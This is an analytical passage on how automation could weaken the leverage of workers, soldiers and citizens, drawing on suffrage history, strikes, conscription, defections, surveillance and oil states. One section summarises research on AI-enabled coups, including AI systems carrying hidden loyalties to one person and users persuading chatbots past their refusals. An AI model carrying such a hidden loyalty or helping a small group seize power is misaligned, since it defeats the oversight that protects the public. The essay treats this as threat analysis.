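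The explanation is weaker than the prediction. If rulers withheld seats because they could placate restless peasants with benefits such as schools instead, unrest should have led to more new schools, especially in districts that had no assembly. The data on schools built between 1860 and 1880 suggest the opposite. Officials may simply have kept power from people they feared. In the Solikamskii district of Perm province, which had a history of large-scale revolt, they gave the landed nobles more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. This is discouraging for people who hope to rely on disorder after they lose their jobs, because unrest that alarms an elite without endangering it may only make the elite more careful about whom it lets into power.

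### What a strike costs

Unlike a riot, a strike does harm only if somebody needs the strikers' work, so automation weakens it more directly than any other part of workers' leverage.

The statistical evidence that strikes won people the vote is thin. Aidt and Jensen note that an earlier study of western Europe from 1880 onwards found more suffrage reform where there were more strikes, but that the pattern does not hold up after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for shocks they shared. National counts of strikes are a crude measure, though, because they barely distinguish a minor stoppage from one that shuts the coal mines.

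The cost of a strike to an employer depends on how much output he loses each day, how soon he can replace the strikers, and how long each side can hold out. Suppose a mine owner loses 1,000 a day, after saving on wages. The miners have savings for 15 days, and replacements would take 40 days to train. The strike can cost him at most 15,000, so he should refuse any demand that would cost more. If the union builds a fund that lasts 30 days, his maximum loss doubles to 30,000. A 60-day fund raises it only to 40,000, because the replacements will be working after 40 days. He can also limit his losses by stockpiling coal.

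If both sides knew all these numbers, they could settle without a strike. Strikes happen partly because neither side knows how long the other will last, and they find out through a stoppage that costs both of them money.

A strike for the vote has a further difficulty, because employers lose money but only the legislature can grant the demand. Such a strike works best when the legislature listens to those employers.

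### Belgium, 1893

Belgium in the 1890s met that condition almost perfectly. Only men who paid enough tax could vote, so most voters had property to lose. Barely 2 percent of Belgians chose the parliament in 1892, according to the Canon van Vlaanderen, an educational guide to Flemish history.

The Belgian Workers' Party called for a strike in 1890 but quickly cancelled it when parliament agreed to consider a reform. Miners in Liège, Charleroi and the Borinage struck in 1891, and parliament still did nothing. On 11 April 1893 it formally refused universal suffrage for men. The next day, angry party members pushed their leader, Jean Volders, who had a reputation for moderation, into endorsing a general strike. The authorities promptly arrested him and Emile Vandervelde, a younger leader.

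The Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College, reports that 15,000 miners near Mons had stopped work and 65 factories in Verviers had shut by 14 April. Strikers blocked streets, some destroyed property, and police charged at demonstrators with sabres. On 17 April a radical member of parliament invited Volders, Vandervelde and a colleague to negotiate, and they agreed to end the strike if parliament abolished the tax qualification. The same day, workers beat the mayor of Brussels with bludgeons, and people died in clashes with the civic guard.

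Parliament had refused the Socialists' demand outright a week earlier, but it gave way on 18 April. A newspaper cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, gives the vote as 119 to 14. Every man over 25 would have a vote, but men with property or education could cast up to three. The party accepted this as an instalment and told its members to go back to work. Many were furious, and there was more bloodshed at Antwerp on the 19th, but the strike was over within days. Afterwards, 28 Socialists won seats in parliament.

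The concession came after only a week of striking, and the timing leaves little doubt that the strike caused it. It is less clear which part of the strike did so. The database attributes the concession to the stoppages and mass demonstrations and discounts the violence. Vandervelde took the same view when he later argued for disciplined strikes, but that argument gave him a reason to discount the violence whatever had happened. Parliament faced idle mines and bloodshed in the same week, so no evidence from 1893 can separate their effects.

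The extra votes let the elite concede the principle of universal male suffrage while limiting its loss of power, and they proved hard to remove. Two more general strikes, in 1902 and 1913, did not immediately win equal votes. The 1913 strike grew by more than 100,000 people over two weeks and obtained a commission of inquiry, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913*. Men got equal votes only after the First World War. Belgian industry needed its miners as much in 1913 as in 1893, so the need for their labor did not guarantee a concession.

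### South Africa, 1990–93

In South Africa, strikers helped to win a part in writing the constitution as well as the vote. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and released its leader, Nelson Mandela. Formal talks opened in December 1991 and stalled in May 1992 over how large a majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. De Klerk's National Party wanted a threshold high enough to let a minority block the text.

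The ANC and its trade union allies responded with "rolling mass action", a campaign of marches, boycotts and strikes that began on 16 June. The following night, men from a migrant workers' hostel killed about 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of complicity and broke off the talks. On 3 and 4 August, a general strike emptied workplaces across the country, and the organizers claimed about four million people took part. In September, soldiers of the Ciskei, one of the nominally independent black homelands, fired on ANC marchers at Bisho and killed 28 of them.

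On 26 September, Mandela and de Klerk signed a Record of Understanding. The government accepted that an elected assembly would write the constitution, within a fixed time and with a procedure for breaking deadlocks.

It is unclear how much of this the strike achieved, because the killings at Bisho also alarmed both sides, and years of sanctions and scarce foreign credit had already hurt the economy. A two-day strike could not ruin the country, but from the turnout the government and employers could see what a longer one could do, and how hard it would be to replace everyone who took part. Employers in a single industry had more room to resist, since mass unemployment made it possible to find new workers. In 1987, about 300,000 black miners struck for three weeks and went back without the raise they wanted, after the mine owners dismissed tens of thousands of them.

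The ANC made concessions to reach the settlement. Joe Slovo, a leading communist in the alliance, argued in 1992 that the ANC could not dictate terms to an enemy it had not defeated, and proposed sharing power for a limited period. The interim constitution, which the negotiators approved in November 1993 and the old parliament enacted in December, entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to a place in the cabinet. It also provided for an amnesty for political crimes, bound the elected assembly to 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed beforehand, and required a new Constitutional Court to check that the final text complied with them.

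Owners obtained section 28, which gave every person the right to acquire and hold property and allowed the state to expropriate it only for public purposes and with compensation. If the state and the owner could not agree on the sum, a court would set it, considering the property's market value, how the owner had acquired it and how he used it. Other sections let people claim back land they had lost under racially discriminatory laws since 1913. Ownership could therefore change, but the new majority could not simply take the old minority's property.

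A guarantee of this kind makes an elite readier to concede. In the example economy of 100 units, voters could tax at 60 percent, which left the elite with 30. If a constitution capped the tax at 40 percent, the elite would keep 40 and the poor would have 60, still more than the 50 they could get by revolting. Both sides can prefer such a bargain to a fight, but the elite's protection can outlast the workers' leverage. Workers can shut down the mines only while the mines depend on their labor, and a property clause still protects the owner after he has replaced them with machines.

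### When a few people hold the last tasks

Full automation would end workers' power to win concessions by striking. Until then, a partly automated economy may depend heavily on the few people whose work machines cannot yet do, so their strikes could still be effective.

Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, ten on each of 100 tasks, and that if any task stops, they all stop. The company produces output worth 100,000 a day and pays each worker 60 a day, which leaves the owner 40,000. If all the workers strike, the owner loses that 40,000, or 40 per striker.

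Machines then take over 95 of the tasks. They cost 9,500 a day to run and nothing when idle. The remaining 50 people still earn 60 each, or 3,000 in total, so the owner now makes 87,500 a day. If those 50 strike, all work stops and he loses 1,750 a day per striker. A strike fund of 300,000 that pays each striker 30 a day would last them 200 days, compared with 10 days for the original workforce.

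| Stage | People who can strike | Owner's loss per day | Loss per striker | Days the fund lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No automation | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 95 percent of tasks automated | 50 | 87,500 | 1,750 | 200 |
| All tasks automated | 0 | 0 | – | – |

In this example, leverage more than doubles as 95 percent of the jobs disappear, then falls to zero once the last five tasks are gone.

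The result depends on nothing running without the 50. If the machines alone could keep up 90 percent of output, a strike would cost the owner only 7,000 a day. The result also depends on how hard the 50 are to replace, and 950 former colleagues are now looking for work. If those colleagues could learn the job in 20 days, no strike could cost more than 1.75 million, however large the fund.

Highly skilled workers can overestimate how much power a strike gives them. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced schedule flying while the government trained replacements. The strikers were essential to the normal flight schedule but less essential to the reduced one, which the country could tolerate for a while.

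Workers who use this leverage also lose it sooner, because raising their pay gives the owner more reason to replace them. Suppose an engineering firm offers to automate the last five tasks for 10 million, with machines that cost 500 a day to run. At the old wage, the owner would save 2,500 a day and take about 11 years to recover the 10 million, so he might not bother. If the 50 workers raise their pay to 1,000 a day each, he would recover it in under seven months.

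The Belgian miners had no vote, so they gained by striking for votes for everyone, but fifty well-placed workers might prefer a raise. An extra 500 a day for each of them would cost the owner 25,000, whereas a 60 percent tax on his profits for the benefit of all 1,000 would cost him 52,500. He would rather pay the 50, and they would do far better too. Workers at a bottleneck have leverage, but the other 950 benefit only if those workers choose to bargain for them.

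In 2026 most economies are still a long way from the last five tasks. People staff the hospitals, repair the power lines and unload the ships, and a general strike would hurt within days. Job losses are a poor guide to how long this will last, because in the example leverage rises during nearly all of them. A better measure would be how much output falls when a particular group stays at home, and how quickly an employer can restore it. A group can lose this leverage without anyone losing a job, if its employer no longer depends on its members but keeps them on.

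### The staff of AI laboratories

AI researchers and engineers are one group that is still hard to replace, and they have used that leverage before. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

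The OpenAI staff's threat to leave was powerful because Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, so the staff risked little, while the company could have lost nearly everyone who knew how to do the work. The same threat would be less effective at slowing AI development, because a rival that hired the people who walked out would presumably put them to work on the same thing. The walkout would damage one laboratory but might barely change the pace of the field. To slow the field, staff would have to refuse to work at several laboratories at once, and they would have no comparable job to go to.

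The difficulty with any public letter, including "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, is that signing it does not stop any work. A letter can show how many people share a view, as the petitions of 1831 did, and it can help them find one another. Its leverage depends on what the signatories would do if their employers ignored it, and on whether the employers believe they would do it.

A strike by AI researchers would also hurt their employer more slowly than a strike by miners, which stops coal production at once. The systems the researchers had already built would keep serving customers and earning money as long as someone kept the computers running. The company would lose future improvements, which matter a great deal if it is in a race and much less if it has a comfortable lead.

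Automated AI research would put these people in a more awkward position than the 50 in the company example. While AI systems take over the coding and routine experiments, the few people who still choose the research directions and check the results become more important, and a handful of them could hold up a great deal of work by refusing to cooperate. But they are also working to automate those last tasks. They would be building their own replacement, rather than waiting for an outside engineer to do it as the 50 did, and they would probably see it coming sooner than anyone else.

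That gives them a reason to act early and to ask for more than a promise of caution. A law, or a right for outsiders to inspect the laboratory, could remain in force after their work is no longer needed. But many hold shares in the companies they would have to stop, and each can reasonably hope that a colleague will take the risk first.

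## Soldiers and police

Soldiers and police can also refuse to work, and an elite they stop obeying usually can't suppress strikes and riots. They have leverage at two times. When war threatens, a government that needs millions of willing recruits may have to offer them something, and governments have sometimes offered the vote. During an uprising, soldiers and police may refuse to shoot protesters. Recruits can bargain only while armies need a great many of them, but a refusal to shoot matters even in a small force if the ruler has nobody else to send. Machines could end either kind of leverage without ending the other.

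### What conscripts can ask for

In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) model an elite that can conscript citizens but cannot force them to fight hard, because officers catch only some of the shirkers. To give soldiers something to lose, the state pays every citizen a yearly transfer and permanently cuts off anyone it catches shirking. The country wins if enough soldiers make an effort; otherwise, a foreign conqueror permanently takes a fixed share of everyone's income.

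This is the same commitment problem, except that the threat is an enemy army rather than a mob. The elite makes its promises during a war and has to keep them in peacetime. It has a reason to keep them, because soldiers it has cheated won't fight if another war comes. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a new war is most likely just after the last one and that the danger then fades. In their model, the elite cannot take back the vote once it has granted it. An elite may therefore be willing to grant the vote right after a war, when breaking its word is dangerous, but unwilling to keep paying transfers through a long peace.

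In the earlier economy of 100 units, the elite receives 60. Suppose the highest workable tax is now 30 percent, so voters would leave the elite with 45. Suppose also that the chance of war is 50 percent in the year after a war and 5 percent in each later year of peace, and that soldiers fight only if they expect almost as much money every year as democracy would give them.

An elite that breaks its promise keeps its full 60 until the next war, which it loses. With a discount factor of 0.9, granting the vote just after a war is better for the elite only if defeat would cost it more than about 47 percent of its income. Transfers must continue during settled peace, when the next war is probably far off, so the elite will keep paying them only if defeat would cost it about 90 percent of its income.

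| Share of income lost in a defeat | What the elite does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 47 percent | Makes no promise that soldiers would believe |
| 47 to 90 percent | Promises the vote and grants it after the war |
| Above 90 percent | Keeps power and pays transfers |

Between 25 and 47 percent, the elite would willingly grant the vote in exchange for victory during the fighting, but the soldiers can predict that the elite will change its mind once it ends.

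Ticchi and Vindigni also show that if fighting hard is little burden to soldiers, the elite doesn't need to grant them the vote, because smaller transfers are enough and the elite can credibly promise them. The same logic applies if officers can catch nearly every shirker, which cameras and sensors make easier. Even partial automation could therefore lead the elite to offer soldiers pay instead of the vote. The theory covers only mass armies. Once machines do the fighting, soldiers' effort no longer decides the war, and the elite has no reason to offer them anything, however terrible a defeat would be.

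### The century of the mass army

Great powers needed a large share of their men for a fairly short time. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) compares the wartime forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The average force was about 95,000 in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms stayed below 2 percent for the first three centuries, then doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

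Onorato and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to railways. Earlier armies carried their supplies by wagon or lived off the land, and an army of a million would soon have starved. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, wartime forces were on average about two million larger than before, and the share of the population serving in them was about two percentage points higher. There was no comparable increase after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with introducing the mass mobilization of citizens.

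After 1970, the date Onorato and colleagues use for the arrival of effective cruise missiles, the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. The evidence for this period is thinner, because great powers have fought few wars since then and nuclear weapons had already given them a reason to avoid wars that need millions of men. Russia and Ukraine have also kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the field since 2022, even though both have missiles and drones.

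Still, many democracies have already given up mass armies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away the vote afterwards. Their governments still needed workers, taxpayers and police, so this shows only that democracy can survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage.

### Votes after wars

The best cases for the theory come from the World Wars. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament extended the vote to all men and many women, which raised the electorate from 8 million to 21 million. Canada gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces in 1917, including nurses and soldiers under 21. The Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote after the war. Belgian men, who had gone on strike for equal votes without success in 1913, got them in 1919.

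Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the pattern more widely in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, which studied countries where some men still lacked the vote. A country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending male suffrage in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. The sample contains only 47 extensions, so the 11.9 percent figure rests on few cases, but it held up under several other methods.

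Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription had no clear effect on other democratic reforms, even just after a war, when returning armed men would have been most dangerous. They conclude that governments were compensating soldiers for the risk of death, not acting mainly out of fear of them. They also found that democracies with conscript armies were no less likely to break down.

The dates on which the great powers made conscription universal, according to Onorato and colleagues, show how little a mass army achieves by itself.

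| Country | Universal conscription | Votes for nearly all men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 (and briefly in 1793–94) | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1919 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

Russians waited more than forty years for the vote and got it through a revolution. Carvalho mentions the samurai as an example of how quickly a weapon can make people dispensable, since their swordsmanship counted for little against conscripts with rifles. But Japan's conscripts didn't gain the samurai's standing, and most could not vote for another half century. China has had universal conscription on paper since 1953 without ever holding a competitive national election.

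Ticchi and Vindigni argue that Germany's exposed borders made defeat so costly that the elite could credibly promise social insurance and keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the same welfare state to frequent threats of revolt, so the German case does not firmly support either theory. France was about as exposed as Germany, had just lost a war to it, and became a democracy in the 1870s.

Some countries also extended the vote without fighting a war. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of countries that introduced universal suffrage between 1915 and 1919 includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral in the First World War. They did mobilize troops to guard their borders, but in Sweden and the Netherlands, fear of revolution in 1918 probably mattered at least as much as mobilization.

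Governments can also reward soldiers with things other than votes. Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites got people to accept mass armies by providing public services, taking less for themselves and teaching the population to think of itself as one nation (Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017).

A group that wins the vote by fighting can be kept from using it after the war. General William Sherman said of Black soldiers in the American Civil War that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot." The Fifteenth Amendment then barred states from denying the vote because of race, but within a generation the southern states had stopped most Black men from voting. In 1944, during the Second World War, the Supreme Court struck down one of their main methods, the whites-only primary election.

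### Refusing to shoot

A crowd can overthrow a government without defeating its army if the soldiers refuse to fight. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth reported that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They think part of the difference is due to defections, in which soldiers, police or officials stop obeying the regime. Soldiers are more reluctant to shoot unarmed people, and changing sides is safer when the other side isn't trying to kill them. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators, and Slobodan Milošević lost power.

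It is hard to tell how often defections decide the outcome, because soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing. In a hypothetical set of 100 uprisings, 40 face regimes that will soon collapse whether or not troops defect, and 60 face regimes that will survive either way. If troops defect in 30 of the 40 and in 6 of the 60, uprisings with defections succeed 83 percent of the time and those without succeed 16 percent of the time, even though the defections made no difference.

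Comparing nonviolent with violent campaigns raises a similar problem. People may take up arms where peaceful protest has no chance, and a movement that the police crush in its first week may never grow large enough to be counted. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, answers that the gap in success rates remains after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it represses people. Chenoweth adds that observers tend to call a regime weak only after it has fallen, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's in Sudan. That is a fair reply, but the most important factor here is how many soldiers privately doubt their orders, and nobody can measure that in advance.

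The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent since 2010. (Violent campaigns have done worse, at 8 percent.) Chenoweth mostly blames the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Another possible reason is that more campaigns began in the 2010s (96, compared with 60 in the previous decade), and some of the additional ones may have had poor prospects from the start.

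Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, which gives soldiers a reason to shoot. Peace Science Digest adds that governments pay off the ruler's inner circle and co-opt members of the opposition. None of this takes advanced technology, and the decline in uprisings' success rate was well under way before AI could have caused it. If uprisings fail more often in the 2030s, some of those failures would probably have happened without AI.

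### How refusal spreads

In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next morning. They killed their commander and went to recruit the neighbouring regiments. By evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them, and the tsar abdicated within the week.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd's behavior can change this quickly, and his model fits soldiers well. Suppose 100 soldiers face a crowd. One will refuse to fire whatever the others do, another will refuse if he sees one refusal, a third if he sees two, and so on. All 100 end up refusing. But if the second man is on leave, only the first refuses. No survey of morale could have distinguished the two units, because they differ by only one man.

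Commanders try to prevent refusals by keeping units apart, punishing the first man to refuse, and bringing in troops from distant provinces who feel little in common with the crowd. Ingesson and colleagues point out, in explaining why conscription doesn't prevent coups, that conscripts who dislike an order may still find it hard to coordinate a refusal. Conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973. The conscripts who refused to follow rebellious French generals in Algeria in 1961 were an exception.

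A ruler can replace senior commanders who refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and his army took part in the June assault under other officers.

So the number of people a ruler needs matters a great deal. Suppose one police officer in twenty would fire on a peaceful crowd. A force of 10,000 then contains 500 such officers, too few for a ruler who needs 5,000. If machines let 50 operators do the same work, the force contains ten times as many as he needs, and he never has to give the order to anyone else.

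But each of the 50 technicians would have more leverage than a policeman has now, and 50 people can conspire more easily than 5,000. A ruler might fear his technicians instead of the crowd. Still, the technicians could bargain for themselves and get nothing for the crowd, as the last workers in an automated factory could.

### What machines had taken over by 2026

For decades, some weapons have fired without a person choosing each target. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, who has usually already picked the target.

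These weapons still depend on many people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. A small attack drone in Ukraine needs only a few, but somebody has to build it, charge it, carry it to the front and decide where to send it. Attacking a radar or a tank is also much easier to automate than clearing a street without killing everyone in it.

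Crowd control has begun to change too. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the occupied West Bank that use AI to track people and can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier still operates them, but from a distance. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that protesters have less influence over security forces who are socially remote from them, and physical distance may have a similar effect because protesters and the operator cannot talk to each other.

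Surveillance has changed more than shooting has. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology.

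The weather helps because no official controls it, but places that buy cameras may also improve their policing in other ways, and news reports miss many Chinese protests. The cameras also did not prevent the demonstrations against Covid restrictions in several large cities in November 2022. The police tracked down participants afterwards, yet the government lifted most of the restrictions within two weeks. The policy was already failing, and the government conceded no political rights.

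Good surveillance can also make the soldiers' loyalty irrelevant. If the police identify the organizers and arrest them at home, no crowd forms and nobody has to order soldiers to fire on one. A few officers can make such an arrest without thinking of it as repression.

Until recently, watching people this closely took a huge staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 170,000 informers in 1989, for a population of 16 million. Software that transcribes calls and matches faces could do much of their work. But the regime already had enough information on 9 October 1989, when its security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig.

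### Seizing power with few helpers

If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might be able to overthrow the rest of the elite as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI would remove this check. They worry about a head of state or military commander whose AI systems obey him personally, whatever the law requires. Developers might also build in a hidden loyalty that persists when other people use the systems. A few people, perhaps inside an AI company, might also have sole access to AI abilities that nobody else could match.

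The argument concerns systems more capable and more widely deployed than those of 2026, so there is no case to test it on. Plotters would also have to get the machines into position while generals, legislators and rival companies could still stop them. The more plausible danger may be that a government automates its army for ordinary defensive reasons, and years later a leader discovers that he no longer needs anyone's consent to use it at home.

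Rulers have a strong motive to automate their armies and police. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. For this reason, von Knebel expects that military AI could make coups less likely and autocrats more secure. The same technology could therefore help someone seize power and then keep it. Other members of the elite have as much reason as the public to object, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar rely on this when they propose outside audits and shared control over the most capable systems.

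### Mechanics, cheap drones and machines that refuse

An automated army still needs people to supply and maintain it, and they could refuse to work, which is a good reason to doubt that leverage will disappear soon. But a mechanic's refusal is a weaker check than a rifleman's. The mechanic works far from the crowd and may not know what the aircraft will do that day. If he stops working, the machines could keep running for days or weeks, and a ruler who has stored enough spare parts can finish a crackdown in that time. Under full automation, the ruler would hardly need mechanics at all.

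Cheap drones are more encouraging for people who want to resist. Rebels in Myanmar have used converted commercial drones against the army since the 2021 coup, and Syrian rebels used their own drones in the offensive that brought down Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. If a few hundred people can threaten an airfield or a minister's house, an elite may have to take them seriously even though it needs nothing from them. But Myanmar's army soon acquired large numbers of drones itself, and a state can usually buy more drones than rebels can and jam their signals.

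Using drones also undermines the older way of winning over an army. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers defect when they can change sides without fearing the people they are joining. A movement that kills soldiers from the air loses that advantage and adopts the methods of violent campaigns, which have succeeded less than one time in ten since 2010. It would have less to lose against machines, which won't defect however peaceful the crowd is.

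Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, much as they already train chatbots to refuse some requests. Such a system might do better than human soldiers, who have obeyed many unlawful orders. But a ruler can change the law or declare an emergency, and whoever can retrain or replace the system can change what it refuses. Users have also repeatedly persuaded chatbots to answer requests they were trained to refuse. The safeguard would need inspectors whom the ruler cannot dismiss, and generals might object to weapons that could mistakenly refuse a lawful order during a war.

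Refusal would also no longer spread from one soldier to the next. A thousand copies of the same system would probably all obey or all refuse, depending on how its developers had trained it. If the force used systems from several developers, some might refuse an order that others obeyed, and one hidden flaw or loyalty could not compromise the whole force. But armed machines that disagreed about an order could themselves be dangerous.

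## Oil states that do not need their people's labor

A ruler with an army of obedient machines would still have to pay for it, and most governments raise money by taxing what people earn and spend. In rentier states, rulers have lived for decades on income that most citizens do nothing to produce. These states are the closest test we have of what happens when a government can do without its people's work. They are only a partial test, because oil money replaces taxes but the state still needs people to work as soldiers, police and nurses.

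### Why untaxed people have less to bargain with

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, using it for governments that receive large rents from foreigners. A rent is the income beyond the cost of production, so if a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to pump and sells for 70, the rent is 60 dollars. Ross (2001) explains in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to require that the rents come from abroad and go directly to the state, and that only a few people be involved in generating them.

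Giacomo Luciani argues that oil changes a king's relationship with his subjects because he does not need to tax them. A king who needs taxes has to get them from people who can hide their goods, move away or refuse to pay, and historians of early modern England and France have traced demands for representation to kings' attempts to raise money. A king with oil wells can leave his subjects untaxed, so they have no payment to withhold. He can also give them schools, houses and government jobs, which they receive as gifts because they have not paid for them, and he decides how much to give.

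Ross describes several other ways oil might keep a ruler in power. The ruler can buy off critics, pay for more police, and make businesses and associations so dependent on his money that they never organize against him. Oil can also make a country rich without giving many of its people the education and specialized jobs that helped people elsewhere to organize.

The weak point is the claim that taxes lead to representation. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but very little pressure for democracy. More recently, Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without giving Saudis an elected parliament. Taxation gives people something to bargain with, but they still have to be able to organize and refuse to pay.

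### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a scale of democracy from 0 to 10 and allowing for income, religion, past regime and a few other differences. By his estimate, a country whose fuel exports equaled about 45 percent of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in 1995, lost 1.5 points because of its oil. Crop exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and earns the state little. The estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent once Ross allowed for other differences between the Arabian Peninsula and the rest of the world.

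He found only modest support for the tax explanation. Governments that relied more on taxing income, profits and sales were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by just 17 percent.

The larger problem is that Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, which rules out fixed differences between countries as an explanation. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

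*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) relies mainly on comparisons within countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that depended on oil or other minerals, higher resource income was associated with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and made two objections. The first is that a country's own past cannot show what would have happened to it without oil. Suppose oil states rise from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale of democracy while similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. Each oil state looks better than it used to, but it has fallen 20 points behind. (Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with their neighbours in a later test. Andersen and Ross reran it and found a harmful effect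 after 1980 in most versions.)

Their second objection is that most of those two centuries contain no useful information. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Splitting the data around 1980 changes the result for the yearly chance of a transition to democracy.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | $500 or more |
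| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Over the 22 years of the second period, a yearly chance of 3.70 percent amounts to a 56 percent chance of at least one transition, and a yearly chance of 0.74 percent amounts to a 15 percent chance. The major oil producers mostly stayed about as autocratic as they had been while other dictatorships fell.

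Andersen and Ross think the cause was the wave of nationalizations that peaked between 1973 and 1976. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If they are right, oil protects a ruler only once he controls the money. They say they cannot prove this, and the timing also fits other explanations. Many of the countries that democratized after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where debt crises and the Soviet collapse weakened dictators, while the United States was protecting several Gulf monarchies. Andersen and Ross allow for the spread of democracy within regions, which probably solves only part of this problem.

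The size of the effect is also uncertain. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984.

Most later work supports the basic pattern. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the evidence. Ross is a party to the dispute, but much of the work he cites is by other people. Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Joseph Wright and colleagues found that oil wealth hindered transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that it helps autocrats fend off rival autocrats, so it protects them from other members of the elite too.

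The best evidence for the tax mechanism comes from a field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers who received a "taxation" treatment monitored their officials more, while those who received a "windfall" treatment did not. Watching a district official is much safer than challenging a dictator, but the experiment avoids the usual problem that countries with oil differ in other ways from those without it.

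Oil does less harm where people already have legal power. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) compared countries that discovered giant oil fields with weighted averages of similar countries that did not. Most of the countries that found oil became less democratic than their comparison average, but those that were already highly democratic did not. But Ross's review cites some studies finding that oil makes weak democracies more likely to break down.

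Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, drawing on work by Thad Dunning, reports that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil. Dunning argues that where private wealth is very unequal, the rich fear that voters will take it, and oil revenue gives voters something else to spend. In the example economy of 100 units, the elite lost 30 of its 60 units under democracy. If the state had another 30 units from oil, voters could have those instead, and the elite would keep its private fortune but lose the chance to pocket the oil money.

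This would help under automation only if much of the new income belonged to the state. If it belonged to the elite, voters would have nothing to tax except the elite's income.

### Kuwait, 1962

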